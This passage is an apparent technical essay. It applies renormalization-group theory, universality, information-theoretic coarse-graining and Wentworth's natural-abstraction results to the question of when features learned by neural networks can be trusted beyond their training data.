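This energy rises until ℓ = 2J/B and then falls, so small islands tend to shrink and large ones grow. The barrier is 8J²/B. With J = 1 and B = 0.1, an island must reach a side of 20 spins and an energy of 80, which has a Boltzmann factor of about 10⁻³⁵ at T = 1. With B = 0.5, the factor is about 10⁻⁷. If the experimenter strengthens the field gradually, the grid stays up long after the down phase has become favorable, then flips abruptly. When the field is swept back, the grid stays down for equally long. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and it is also why small drops of very pure water can stay liquid down to almost −40 °C. Predicting m inside the hysteresis range requires knowing the grid's previous phase as well as its temperature and field.

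None of this requires a large correlation length. Averages within each phase can stay steady until the jump, so more data on the old variables may not reveal that they are about to become inadequate.

Finding the new variables is harder than adding them. The notebook *Phase Transitions and Critical Phenomena* lists as an open question whether one can deduce an order parameter from the microscopic energy function or from macroscopic observations. Palessandro proves that for a model with infinitely many microscopic states, even with a complete list of candidate variables, no algorithm can decide for every candidate whether prediction will ever require it. The model's dynamics can carry out any computation, so the problem is equivalent to deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. For a finite system, an exhaustive search would answer the question, although it could take impossibly long.

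By analogy, a learned feature would fail in this way if it predicted a network's behavior on one kind of data, but the network's behavior on another kind depended on a different feature.

### Variables that obey no local law

The spins of the Ising model follow a Boltzmann distribution whose energy function, H, couples only neighboring spins. If we replace each block of spins with a single block spin, the block spins also have a probability distribution. In the usual renormalization group, we assume that this is again a Boltzmann distribution, with a new energy function H′, and track how the energy function changes as we repeat the replacement.

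H′ may link distant spins, and many spins at once, as long as the total strength of the terms involving any one spin is finite. A distribution with such an energy function is a Gibbs measure. Every Gibbs measure is quasilocal, which means that if we fix all the spins in a large enough region around a given spin, the spins farther away have almost no influence on it.

Two theorems in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* (van Enter, Fernández and Sokal, 1992) show that H leads to at most one H′, and that H′ changes continuously with H wherever it exists. The only serious failure left is that H′ may not exist.

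The theorems ruled out an earlier proposal, based partly on simulations, that the block spins of an up-magnetized grid acquire an upward field. Without a field, an island of the opposite phase adds energy only along its boundary, so in two dimensions the probability that a region of side L in the up phase is mostly down shrinks like e^(−cL), where c is a constant. An upward field would make it shrink much faster, like e^(−cL²). A mostly-down region usually produces mostly-down block spins, so the block spins are mostly down too often to have acquired an upward field.

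To show that H′ can fail to exist, van Enter and colleagues completed an argument by the mathematician Robert Israel about the simplest coarse-graining, called decimation. It keeps the spins whose two coordinates are both even and hides the other three quarters. Suppose the kept spins form a checkerboard of ups and downs. A hidden spin between two kept ones then feels equal and opposite pulls, and a hidden spin with two odd coordinates has no kept neighbors. The hidden spins therefore form a magnet of their own, with no field. Summing over the in-between spins leaves an ordinary square grid with coupling

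K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K

where K = J/T. A square grid orders when its coupling exceeds 0.441. K′ exceeds that value when K is above 0.764, which for J = 1 means a temperature below 1.31.

Below that temperature, the hidden spins have an up phase and a down phase, and distant kept spins can determine which one they are in. A ring of up spins around the checkerboard biases the hidden spins at the edge upward, and their ordering carries this bias to the center. At T = 1, the hidden spins beside the central kept spin average about +0.95 with an up ring and −0.95 with a down ring, however wide the checkerboard is. If we let the central spin vary, its probability of pointing up depends on the ring, even though every kept spin in between is fixed. No quasilocal energy function can produce this dependence. A large checkerboard is extremely unlikely, but the proof only requires its probability to be nonzero.

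Van Enter and colleagues proved similar results at low temperature for more familiar summaries, including majority votes in 7 × 7 blocks and averages over blocks with an even side. The distribution of spins on a cold, magnetized grid also eventually stops being quasilocal if the spins start to flip independently at random. On trees, which are branching networks without loops, the Ising model loses quasilocality and later regains it. In *Dynamical Gibbs-non-Gibbs transitions for finite-alphabet models on trees*, Schubert, Bergmann and Külske (2026) extend this recovery result to a broader class of models and find others in which the loss persists.

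For decimation on the square grid, H′ exists at the critical temperature, T_c = 2.27, even though the correlation length diverges there. Haller and Kennedy (1995), in *Absence of renormalization group pathologies near the critical temperature*, proved that H′ exists whenever 1/T is less than 1.36 times its critical value, which means at every temperature above about 1.67. The proof of failure covers temperatures below 1.31, and neither result applies between 1.31 and 1.67.

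This is because H′ depends on how the hidden spins behave after we fix the kept ones. Fixing a quarter of the spins interrupts the long-range correlations, so the hidden spins can be disordered even when the full grid is critical. Haller and Kennedy's condition is roughly that the hidden spins stay disordered for every arrangement of the kept spins. Conversely, Cirillo and Olivieri note that a system far from any transition may have an arrangement of block spins for which the hidden spins undergo a first-order transition.

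Haller and Kennedy's theorem does not show that a local law always survives at critical points, because it covers only the first step of a procedure that physicists repeat many times. Van Enter's review, *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce*, also cites some coarse-grainings that destroy the Gibbs property at a critical point and others that destroy it at arbitrarily high temperatures. Whether a local law exists therefore depends on the choice of summary as well as the state of the system.

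One repair is to choose different variables. Bricmont, Kupiainen and Lefevere recommend describing cold magnets by the boundaries between up and down regions instead of by spins (*Renormalizing the Renormalization Group Pathologies*, 2000). Other researchers accept an energy function that works for all arrangements except a set with zero probability, though van Enter is unsure whether the whole renormalization group can be based on such a function.

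Arz (2026), in *Cluster Representation of Renormalization Group Transformations*, does without H′ and follows the probability distribution itself, using 2 × 2 blocks. Each block spin takes the shared direction if all four spins agree and a random direction if they are tied. If they split three to one, it takes the minority direction with probability α. For α between 0 and 1/4, Arz proved that repeated coarse-graining leads to completely random spins above T_c and fully aligned spins below it, as physicists expect. For α between 1/4 and 1/2, the minority direction is chosen more often than its share of the spins, and the block spins become random at every temperature. The coarse-grained description then loses all trace of the magnetization, even when the underlying magnet is ordered. The behavior exactly at T_c remains an open question for α below 1/4.

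These theorems concern infinite grids. A finite grid always has some H′, because taking the logarithm of each arrangement's probability gives one, but that H′ may contain strong links between distant spins. The lack of a local law also doesn't ruin every prediction. Van Enter notes that physicists had approximated energy functions that turned out not to exist, and had still drawn plausible conclusions from the approximations.

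Greenspan and colleagues warn that, by analogy, a summary of a network could be "highly nonlocal", with each feature depending on many remote ones, if it is based on a wrong idea of which parts interact closely.

A growing correlation length is thus a reasonable warning of large fluctuations and of some missing slow variables, but a change of variables or the loss of a local law can occur even when the correlation length doesn't grow.

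| Failure | Cause | Where it occurs | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuations too large to ignore | The law uses only average values | The critical regime; late-time correlations in ordinary fluids | Add noise, or use the renormalization group |
| Missing slow variable | An omitted quantity changes as slowly as the retained ones | Fluids near a critical point; other systems with slow internal changes | Add the variable, as in Hydro+ |
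| Change of variables | A new phase requires different variables | Phase boundaries, with coexistence and hysteresis at first-order transitions | Separate variables for each phase, plus phase fractions and history |
| No local law | Hidden details carry influence over long distances | Many coarse-grainings at low temperature; some at other temperatures | Choose other variables, or follow the distribution itself |

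## Which changes a coarse variable should survive

Averages become unreliable at critical points, but coarse-grained description does not fail entirely, because some of the most widely shared laws in physics hold there. A fluid and a magnet have little in common microscopically, but near their critical points the density difference between liquid and vapor vanishes with the same exponent as the magnetization, and the fluid's compressibility diverges with the same exponent as the magnet's physical susceptibility.

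Physicists call this agreement universality, and systems with the same critical exponents belong to the same universality class. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, stress that the limits of universality are what needed explaining. Mean-field theory already predicted the same exponents for almost every system, but those exponents were wrong. The real exponents depend on the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the order parameter and the range of the interactions, and on very little else. A solid magnet made of thin sheets counts as two-dimensional if spins in different sheets do not interact.

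The renormalization group explains this pattern by separating changes that alter a system's large-scale behavior from those that do not. If we could sort changes in the data in a similar way for learned features, we would know which ones the features should survive.

### One renormalization step

In a renormalization step, we group the spins into blocks b sites wide, replace each block with one summary spin, and shrink all lengths by a factor of b, so that neighboring summary spins are again one unit apart. The next step starts from the summary spins' energy function, H′.

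For a one-dimensional chain, we can do this exactly by keeping every second spin. With K = J/T, neighboring spins have a correlation of tanh K, and spins two places apart have a correlation of tanh² K. The kept spins again form a chain with links only between neighbors, so their coupling K′ satisfies

tanh K′ = tanh² K

With J = 1 and a starting temperature of 1, the kept spins behave like a chain at a temperature of 1.51. The next steps give 2.86 and 8.8, and the temperature rises without limit. At large enough scales, a chain at any temperature above zero looks completely disordered, which is why the chain has no phase transition.

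For a two-dimensional system, wherever H′ exists, each energy function is a point in a space with one axis for every possible coupling. A renormalization step moves points in this space, and a fixed point is one it leaves in place. Each step divides the correlation length by b, so the correlation length at a fixed point must be either zero or infinite, and the fixed point is critical if it is infinite.

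Different magnets at their own critical temperatures move toward the same critical fixed point. The critical temperature is 2.27 for a square grid and 3.64 for a triangular grid, where each spin has six neighbors. After enough coarse-graining steps, though, the two grids at their critical temperatures have nearly the same energy function, so they have the same exponents.

### Relevant and irrelevant changes

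Now suppose that a system differs slightly from the fixed point. Near the fixed point, we can write any small difference as a combination of quantities called scaling variables, each of which changes by a constant factor at every step:

u′ = b^y u

The difference grows if y is positive, which makes the change relevant, and shrinks if y is negative, which makes it irrelevant. If y is zero, the change is marginal, and we need a more careful calculation to determine what happens. The factors for the two-dimensional Ising model, with blocks two sites wide, are as follows.

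| Change | y | Factor per step | Factor after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature moved away from T_c | 1 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Magnetic field switched on | 15/8 | 3.7 | about 440,000 |
| An irrelevant change to the couplings | −2 | 1/4 | about one millionth |

These factors apply only while the difference remains small. The two positive values of y are enough to derive the exponents given in earlier sections. Each step halves the correlation length and doubles the distance from T_c, so the correlation length must be proportional to 1/|T − T_c|.

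The field contributes an energy proportional to the field times the total magnetization, and a coarse-graining step must leave this energy unchanged. The step multiplies the field by 2^(15/8) and divides the number of spins by 4, so the magnetization per spin, m, must grow by a factor of 4/2^(15/8), or 2^(1/8). Doubling the distance from T_c therefore multiplies m by 2^(1/8), which gives the exponent of 1/8 found in the exact solution.

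### Why the same laws hold where averages fail

A long correlation length causes both universality and the failure of averages. If a magnet is a thousandth of T_c away from its critical temperature, that distance takes about ten doublings to become large. By then, an irrelevant change with y = −2 has shrunk to about a millionth of its original size. If the magnet starts a quarter of T_c away, the distance becomes large after only two doublings, and the irrelevant change is still a sixteenth of its original size. Microscopic differences therefore disappear most completely near T_c, where averages also fail because the correlation length is long and a region contains few independent blocks.

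*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) contrasts critical points with diffusion. The diffusion equation is simple because fluctuations are large only at the microscopic scale and average out above it, whereas the laws near a critical point are simple even though fluctuations are large at every scale.

The variables that work there are the scaling variables. Let t be the distance to T_c as a fraction of T_c. For a large grid near its critical point, temperature and field then enter the magnetization through a single combination:

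m = |t|^(1/8) f(B/|t|^(15/8))

The function f has one form above T_c and another below it, and both are the same throughout the universality class once we choose suitable units for m and B. If an experimenter moves four times closer to T_c and makes the field 13.5 times weaker, m should fall by a factor of 1.19 in any magnet in the class. A description that neglects fluctuations predicts the wrong numbers.

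But the new description also has a different target, Y. It predicts averages over many samples and the full distribution of m, but not the magnetization of one particular critical grid. Universality therefore lets the laws hold at a critical point, but the average over an individual grid still fluctuates as much as before.

### What coarse data reveal about the parameters

We can also describe relevance in terms of what somebody could learn from incomplete data. Suppose a physicist wants to estimate a parameter θ of a system, such as its temperature, from observations x. The Fisher information measures how much the data can reveal about θ:

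g = −⟨∂² ln P(x|θ)/∂θ²⟩

With plenty of data, the smallest achievable error is about 1/√g, so quadrupling the information g halves this error. For several parameters, g becomes a matrix. Its eigenvectors are combinations of parameters, and its eigenvalues show how precisely the data determine each combination.

A random walk is the simplest illustration. Raju, Machta and Sethna (2017), in *Information loss under coarse-graining*, calculated how much information remains when an observer records a particle's position only once every n steps. Information about the average drift stays the same, because the estimate depends only on where the walk starts and ends. Information about the variance of the steps falls as 1/n, and information about their skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) falls as 1/n². Recording one position in 100 therefore leaves the error in the drift unchanged, but makes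 the error in the variance 10 times larger and the error in the skewness 100 times larger.

Machta and colleagues tested the same idea on a critical Ising grid of 64 × 64 spins. The model's 13 parameters were a magnetic field and couplings between spins at various short distances. They repeatedly discarded half of the remaining spins in a checkerboard pattern. At each stage, they calculated how much information the remaining spins contained about the original parameters.

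Two combinations, the field and the distance from the critical temperature, kept nearly all their information. The others lost it at the rates renormalization predicts, which are a factor of 2 per halving for y = 0, 8 for y = −2 and 32 for y = −4. After six halvings, which leave only 64 spins, information about a combination with y = −2 would have fallen by a factor of about 260,000.

Raju and colleagues derived this pattern for more general systems, assuming that the parameters change linearly under renormalization. They call part of the argument technical and say that their confidence in the result comes from the earlier simulations. The derivation also shows that the data never gain information about a relevant change, even though the change grows in H′, because discarding spins cannot add information. The information survives at first, but Machta and colleagues show that it too declines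 once the gaps between the observed spins are as wide as the correlation length.

Similar hierarchies occur far from critical points. Machta and colleagues found them in models from systems biology and in a small neural network, where a few combinations of parameters mattered a great deal and most hardly mattered. These hierarchies are not enough to place the models in universality classes because, as Freeborn points out, they do not provide a fixed point, a class of systems that share it, or a list of changes that the systems' behavior should survive.

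*Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compressing a system's parameters from compressing its states. The Fisher calculations concern parameters, such as temperature and couplings, whereas a learned feature summarizes a state, such as one arrangement of spins or one piece of text. Finding good features therefore requires a different method.

### Learning a block spin from samples

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, trained a network to find such a summary using only sample arrangements of spins, without giving it the energy function or a rule for summarizing a block.

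1. Choose a small block of spins, such as a 2 × 2 square.
2. Surround it with a buffer, a band of spins that the method ignores.
3. Treat the spins beyond the buffer as the environment.
4. Compress the block into a summary h, and adjust the compression until the mutual information between h and the environment is as large as possible.
5. Apply the same compression across the whole grid, and repeat the procedure on the smaller grid of summaries.

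The buffer matters because purely local correlations make a spin a good predictor of its immediate neighbors. With those neighbors excluded, h can score well only by keeping something that affects distant spins.

When summarizing a 2 × 2 block with a single two-valued variable, the network gave all four spins equal weight, which amounts to the majority rule that physicists already used. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then applied up to four coarse-graining steps to grids of 128 × 128 spins at various temperatures. Grids that started below T_c became effectively colder at each step and those that started above it became hotter, which located the critical point to within 1%. The rate of this divergence gave a correlation-length exponent of 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1. The 15% uncertainty is large but excludes the mean-field value of 1/2.

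In blocks of 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 spins, the network gave most of the weight to spins on the boundary, which interact directly with the outside, rather than weighting all spins equally as majority rule does. For a long one-dimensional block, Koch-Janusz and Ringel calculated that copying a single end spin preserves more information about the environment than a vote between the two end spins, and that a vote of the whole block preserves almost none. So averaging a block can summarize it poorly even when the goal is to predict large-scale behavior.

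A harder test used dimers, tiles that each cover two neighboring sites, arranged so that every site is covered exactly once. Their large-scale behavior depends on a field that is hard to see in the tiles. Physicists originally found this field through a mathematical mapping, but the network recovered it from samples alone. Freeborn reports a more precise result from *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021), which estimated the field's scaling dimension as 1.00037, against a theoretical value of 1. The scaling dimension Δ determines how quickly correlations fall with distance r at a critical point, where they are proportional to r^(−2Δ).

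Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added a distraction to the dimers, in the form of pairs of spins that always fluctuated together but had no connection to the tiles or to other pairs. Their method gave these spins zero weight. They then trained a standard network of the same type to reproduce the data as accurately as possible. With only a few hidden units, it learned the spin pairs and not the dimers. Learning the pairs was sensible for this task because they were the most regular pattern in the data, but it discarded everything that mattered at large scales.

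Sparse autoencoders also learn by reconstructing their input, so they could in principle find features as local and unimportant as a spin pair. The dimer experiment shows that the training objective can determine which features a network finds in the same data, but it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find such unimportant features in language models.

### Freeborn's conditions for trusting a learned variable

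If nobody had recognized the network's summary as majority rule, we would have a formula that worked on the samples but no familiar name for it. Freeborn gives a four-premise argument about what would justify relying on such a variable beyond those samples.

1. A variable can predict every observed case while tracking something that merely accompanies the target. More data from the same source cannot rule this out.
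2. A variable belongs to the system's large-scale physics if its relation to the target holds under every change that should make no difference. If any such change breaks the relation, the variable is a proxy.
3. Somebody must specify these changes independently of the variable's own successes. Otherwise, we could excuse every failure by deciding afterwards that the change was supposed to matter.
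4. We can certify a variable only if we have a range specified in this way and good reason to believe that the relation holds across all of it, including cases that nobody has tried.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Marsili and Roudi (2022), in *Quantifying relevance in learning and inference*, take the opposite approach and define relevance from the data alone, without specifying a task. (Their "relevance" differs from relevance in renormalization.) In their example, dogs appear outdoors more often than cats do, so the background of the picture is a relevant feature. This fairly describes what a network may learn, but by the same reasoning snow is relevant to recognizing wolves, so a measure of this kind cannot identify the snow detector as a proxy.

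The second premise is less convincing as a practical standard. Freeborn allows for small corrections that the theory predicts, but a variable that fails under one obscure change still counts as a proxy, just like one that fails under common changes. Someone deciding whether to use a feature would also want to know how often and how badly it fails.

The learned Ising variable meets the conditions through both theory and experiment. According to renormalization theory, changing the shape of the grid or adding weak links to more distant neighbors should make no difference, but adding a dimension or sufficiently long-range interactions may. Physicists had worked out this classification before anyone trained the network.

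There is also a reason to expect the training method to find the right variable. Freeborn cites Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, who showed that under suitable assumptions, this kind of compression keeps the quantities with the lowest scaling dimensions. On a long critical cylinder of circumference L, the correlations of a quantity with scaling dimension Δ fall with distance x along the cylinder as

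e^(−2πΔx/L)

In the Ising model, Δ is 1/8 for the spins and 1 for the local energy. At a distance of one circumference, the factor is 0.46 for the spins and only 0.002 for the energy. A summary that can keep only one quantity therefore contains far more information about a distant environment if it keeps the spins' overall direction. Because Δ = 2 − y in two dimensions, the spins' overall direction is also the quantity linked to the most relevant change, the magnetic field.

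Finally, the exponent of 1.0 ± 0.15 and the dimer result show that the method works in practice on systems whose answers physicists already know. Freeborn argues that none of this evidence would be enough alone. For example, Arz's block rule with frequent minority choices erases the magnetization of an ordinary Ising magnet, so knowing the universality class does not guarantee that a particular summary is good. The certificate also applies only to equilibrium systems of this kind, and direct demonstrations exist for only a few lattice models.

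The certificate also does not rule out failures at critical points. Temperature is a relevant direction, so the variable may behave differently as the temperature approaches T_c.

### Softness in glass-forming liquids

If a liquid cools quickly enough, it may become a glass, which is rigid but as disordered as the liquid was. Its particles mostly stay where they are, and small groups occasionally rearrange. In 2015 Ekin Cubuk and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which particles were about to do so. It takes a list F of measurements of the distances and angles among a particle's neighbors and computes a quantity that they named softness:

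S = w · F − c

where the weights w and the threshold c come from training. In later simulations, about 90% of the particles on the verge of rearranging had positive softness. The probability of a rearrangement also fitted a formula that physicists often use for escape over an energy barrier:

P(rearrange | S) ∝ exp[Σ(S) − ΔE(S)/T]

Here ΔE is the barrier height, which changes roughly in proportion to softness, and Σ is a contribution from entropy. This relation looks much more like a physical law than a classifier's score normally does, and some researchers have described softness as an order parameter for glasses.

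Freeborn argues that we cannot certify softness yet. We can calculate it, but nobody has identified it with density, stress or another known property, or derived it from the forces between particles. That doesn't necessarily disqualify it, since the case for the Ising variable does not depend on recognizing majority rule. The more serious problem is that physicists don't agree on which changes the barrier formula should survive. Glasses have no established universality class, and one group of theories explains their slow motion without giving local structure a governing role. Testing softness on many more materials therefore might not tell us which failures would count against it.

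Direct evidence also shows that the method can give wrong answers. Swain, Ridout and Nemenman (2024), whose work Freeborn describes, applied the softness procedure to a solvable model whose barrier they had set themselves. The procedure recovered the correct barrier from unlimited clean data, but with realistic amounts of data it gave a barrier that was consistently too low, even though its predictions remained accurate and the formula still seemed to fit. Adding a measurement that was merely correlated with the true cause could also lead to a wrong result, even when data were plentiful.

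These results cast doubt on inferring a physical barrier from good predictions, but they don't show that softness is a proxy in real glasses. Freeborn recommends suspending judgment and describes how a theory of glasses could settle the matter. The theory might specify in advance that changing the density changes the number of soft particles but not the barrier formula, and a new prediction would then follow from this. Researchers have begun to build such models but are still revising the range of materials and conditions they apply to. If they narrow that range after every failure, no result could count against softness.

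### Applying the criterion to language

Freeborn does not discuss language models, but the criterion is easy to apply to them. For example, a probe might read from a model's activations whether a film review is favorable. The proposed relation is that the probe's output predicts whether the reviewer liked the film. The output should stay the same when one film's title is replaced with another's or when British spelling is switched to American, but it should change when "not" is inserted before "good". Other cases, such as sarcasm, are less clear. A sarcastic review uses favorable words to express an unfavorable opinion, which could count either as a change of style that the probe should survive or as a different kind of text outside its range.

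Anyone who uses the probe can write a list like this, and the list would be independent of the probe's record if they wrote it beforehand. But for the Ising model, renormalization also explains why the large-scale behavior survives the changes on the list. Those changes shrink at every step, which justifies confidence about untested magnets. A list based on what users want from a probe gives no reason to expect that the probe will meet it, so each item needs its own test.

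Linguistic theory can do somewhat better for narrow features. In English, a verb agrees with its subject, not the nearest noun, so we write "the keys to the cabinet are here". A researcher can therefore say, before looking at a model, that a feature tracking the subject's number should survive any change to the noun in between. Speakers still differ on some cases of agreement. The British often say "the team are" where Americans say "the team is". More importantly, grammar describes how people use the language, which does not imply that a feature learned from examples will follow the rule in sentences unlike the training data.

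For language data as a whole, no one has specified a range comparable to the one for the Ising class. One obstacle is the lack of an agreed way to coarse-grain text. Greenspan and colleagues, who want to base interpretability tools on renormalization, list context length and the main patterns of correlation among activations as possible scales. They expect different theoretical descriptions to use different scales. "Nearby" also has several possible meanings, since two words can be close in the text, in a grammatical tree or in the model's activations. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method cannot start until one is chosen, because it uses distance to define the buffer and the distant environment.

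Which changes a coarse variable should survive could also depend on what the variable is meant to predict. If someone replaces "colour" with "color" throughout a document, its topic stays the same, but a feature that identifies British authors may fail. Similarly, in physics, the shape of the grid affects T_c but not the exponents. The difference is that physicists have calculated which large-scale quantities depend on which details.

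Raju and colleagues suggest that when nobody can calculate a system's renormalization flow, one could coarsen the data repeatedly and check which combinations of parameters keep their Fisher information. For language, this would require a model of text with adjustable parameters and a choice of coarsening, such as keeping only every tenth sentence. The result would identify which properties of the text survive that coarsening, but it would not by itself show that a feature inside a network tracks one of them.

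High accuracy on more text from the same source gives little of the evidence that Freeborn asks for. The weakness of the classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism appeared only when the researchers changed the source of the text, which should not have affected the topic.

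## Scale separation and the theory of natural abstractions

Freeborn's criterion requires a list of changes that a variable should survive, and nobody has such a list for language. The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests another way to find dependable summaries. It holds that the world contains small high-level summaries that many different minds and machines will learn to use, because those summaries keep most of what anyone can predict. If this is true of a network's training data, the network's features should tend to match human concepts.

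John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), developed the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions* splits it into two claims. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions are functions of information that the system being observed conserves or repeats in many places. The paper also says that the set of abstractions must be roughly discrete. For example, one observer of a rotating gear may track its speed while another tracks both its speed and its temperature. If observers could equally well track any weighted sum of the two, there would be a continuum of possible abstractions and little reason for two observers to agree.

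### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and it usually arrives garbled. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem describes what information about the message survives. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version that the nth player hears. Each player hears only the previous version, so the mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) can never increase along the line. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on, each version contains almost exactly the same information about M₀ as the one before, and a listener would assign nearly the same probabilities to M₀ after hearing either. Those probabilities are therefore conserved along the line and carry all the information that survives.

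For example, suppose the message is a yes or a no, and each player reverses it by mistake 1% of the time. The first player passes on 0.92 bits of information. After 100 players about 0.013 bits remain, and after 500 about a billionth of a bit. But if the players always get the number of words right, it stays correct however many times the message is repeated. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the positions of the molecules but conserve their number and total energy, which is why these quantities help predict the distant future.

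Erik and colleagues prove the theorem formally, but it doesn't imply that the surviving information is small, since players who never make mistakes pass on everything. It also describes only the limit of an infinitely long line. In a magnet, distance corresponds to the length of the line, and the information that one spin gives about a distant one is roughly proportional to the square of their correlation. At T = 2.3, where the correlation length is 42, moving from 420 to 840 spins away reduces this information about a billionfold. At the critical temperature T_c, doubling the distance leaves about 70% of it. The information there still vanishes in the limit, but a good deal remains at any distance that matters in practice, and no conserved quantity carries it.

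### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a version that works at finite distances. It considers two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, and a summary Λ that must meet two conditions.

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂. In the approximate version, the entropies H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), which measure the remaining uncertainty about Λ in bits, are both at most some small ε.

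A summary that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, in a gas at equilibrium, one can estimate the temperature from any sizable region, and the detailed states of two well-separated regions are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

The main theorem is that any summary Λ that satisfies mediation determines every summary Λ′ that satisfies redundancy. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we fix Λ. Redundancy means that we can compute Λ′ from either variable alone. A quantity that we can compute from either of two independent variables must be constant, so Λ′ is constant once we fix Λ.

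In the approximate version, the errors add. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and two batches of 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority result in one batch nearly satisfies redundancy, because knowing the other batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most twice that, about 0.12 bits.

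Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but use different internal variables to explain how the two quantities are related. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, exactly when hers is a natural latent. The theorem above shows that this condition is sufficient. It is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice's must be computable from either one.

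A natural latent need not exist. An exact one requires the parts to share some quantity perfectly and to be otherwise independent. Three flips of a biased coin are independent given the bias, but one flip is not enough to determine the bias.

The guarantee also depends on Alice and Bob making the same predictions, which matters a great deal under distribution shift. In the wolf and husky training photographs, either the animal or the background was enough to identify the kind of picture. If the other details of the animal and the background were unrelated, then whether a photograph showed a wolf in snow or a husky without snow would be a natural latent of those photographs. It would stop being one once huskies appeared in snow. A person who has seen other huskies makes different predictions from the start, so the theorem does not guarantee that the network's variable will translate into that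 person's concepts.

### Selecting one direction in a cold magnet

A summary is most useful if one can still reason locally after learning its value. Someone who sees from one corner of a cold magnet that most spins point up should be able to make predictions about a distant patch without modeling all the spins in between. But "most spins point up" is a statement about the whole magnet, and learning it could in principle link every spin to every other. *Conditional On Long-Range Signal, Ising Still Factors Locally* gives an informal argument that this does not happen at low temperature.

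With no field, the Boltzmann distribution is a product of terms that each involve one pair of neighboring spins. The argument keeps this form while restricting the magnet to one direction:

1. Let M = Σ sᵢ be the total magnetization of N spins. At low temperature its distribution has two peaks, one for each direction, separated by a distance of order N. Within one peak the direction is fixed and distant regions are nearly independent, so the central limit theorem gives the peak a width of order √N.
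2. Multiply the probability of every arrangement by e^(M/λ) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. An upward field of strength T/λ has the same effect.
3. Choose λ much larger than the width of a peak and much smaller than the distance between the peaks. Within a peak, M/λ hardly changes, so the relative probabilities of different arrangements stay almost the same. Between the peaks it changes a lot, so almost all the probability moves to the up peak.
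4. Because M is a sum over spins, e^(M/λ) is a product of factors e^(sᵢ/λ), one for each spin. The new distribution is therefore still a product of terms that involve single spins or neighboring pairs.

For a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 spins at T = 2, the peaks lie at about ±911,000 and each is about 880 wide, so λ can be much larger than the width of a peak and still much smaller than the distance between the peaks. With λ = 40,000, which corresponds to a field of only 0.00005, the factor changes by about 2% over one peak width, but is about 6 × 10¹⁹ times larger at one peak than at the other.

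The argument does not define what it means by approximation, but we can check the approximation with relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The relative entropy between the magnet restricted to its up peak and the magnet in this weak field is less than 0.001 bits for all million spins together.

This is consistent with the proof by van Enter and colleagues that block spins can lose their local law at low temperature. Their result concerns the distribution of a few summary spins once the others are hidden, whereas here every spin remains in the description.

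### No intermediate field at the critical temperature

The third step requires the peaks to be much farther apart than they are wide. Below T_c, on a grid of side L, the separation grows as L² and the width grows as L, so the ratio of separation to width increases with L. At T_c, the typical size of M is proportional to L^(15/8), and the distribution of M/L^(15/8) approaches a fixed shape as the grid grows. The separation and the width therefore both grow as L^(15/8), and their ratio approaches a constant.

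On grids whose opposite edges are joined, the fixed shape has two broad humps, each with a width roughly a quarter of its distance from zero. The table compares this with lower temperatures for L = 1,000. In each row, λ is the geometric mean of the width and the separation, the best compromise between them.

| Temperature | Peak positions | Peak width | Separation ÷ width | Change in e^(M/λ) over one width | Change between peaks |
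|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±911,000 | 880 | 2,100 | 2% | 6 × 10¹⁹ times |
| 2.2 | ±785,000 | 3,300 | 480 | 5% | 3 × 10⁹ times |
| 2.26 | ±613,000 | 20,000 | 62 | 14% | 2,700 times |
| T_c ≈ 2.269 | about ±430,000 | about 100,000 | about 8 | about 40% | about 18 times |

Making the grid ten times wider multiplies the ratio of separation to width by ten in the first three rows and leaves it unchanged in the last. At T_c, a field weak enough to preserve the shape of the up hump leaves a substantial chance that the magnet points down. A field strong enough to rule that out distorts the hump by making large down islands rarer than they would be in a magnet that pointed up without a field. No field strength avoids both problems, however large the grid is.

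The first step also fails. It relied on distant regions being nearly independent given the overall direction, but at T_c islands of every size still connect them, so the direction does not satisfy mediation. The direction does not satisfy redundancy well either, because a corner's average differs so much from the whole grid's that it may well point the wrong way.

At T_c, the Boltzmann distribution of the spins is still a product of local terms, but no small summary separates distant regions and leaves simple local problems. On a finite grid, this failure occurs throughout the critical regime. Well above T_c, there is no long-range signal to account for, so the original local description is enough.

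*Conditional On Long-Range Signal, Ising Still Factors Locally* restricts the argument in the same way. It requires well-separated peaks, a form of scale separation that many but not all systems have. What should replace it in other systems is an open problem. The paper suggests that the replacement will probably involve some structure other than a network of local links, and that this structure should reduce to local links wherever scales separate.

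### Different latents in different phases

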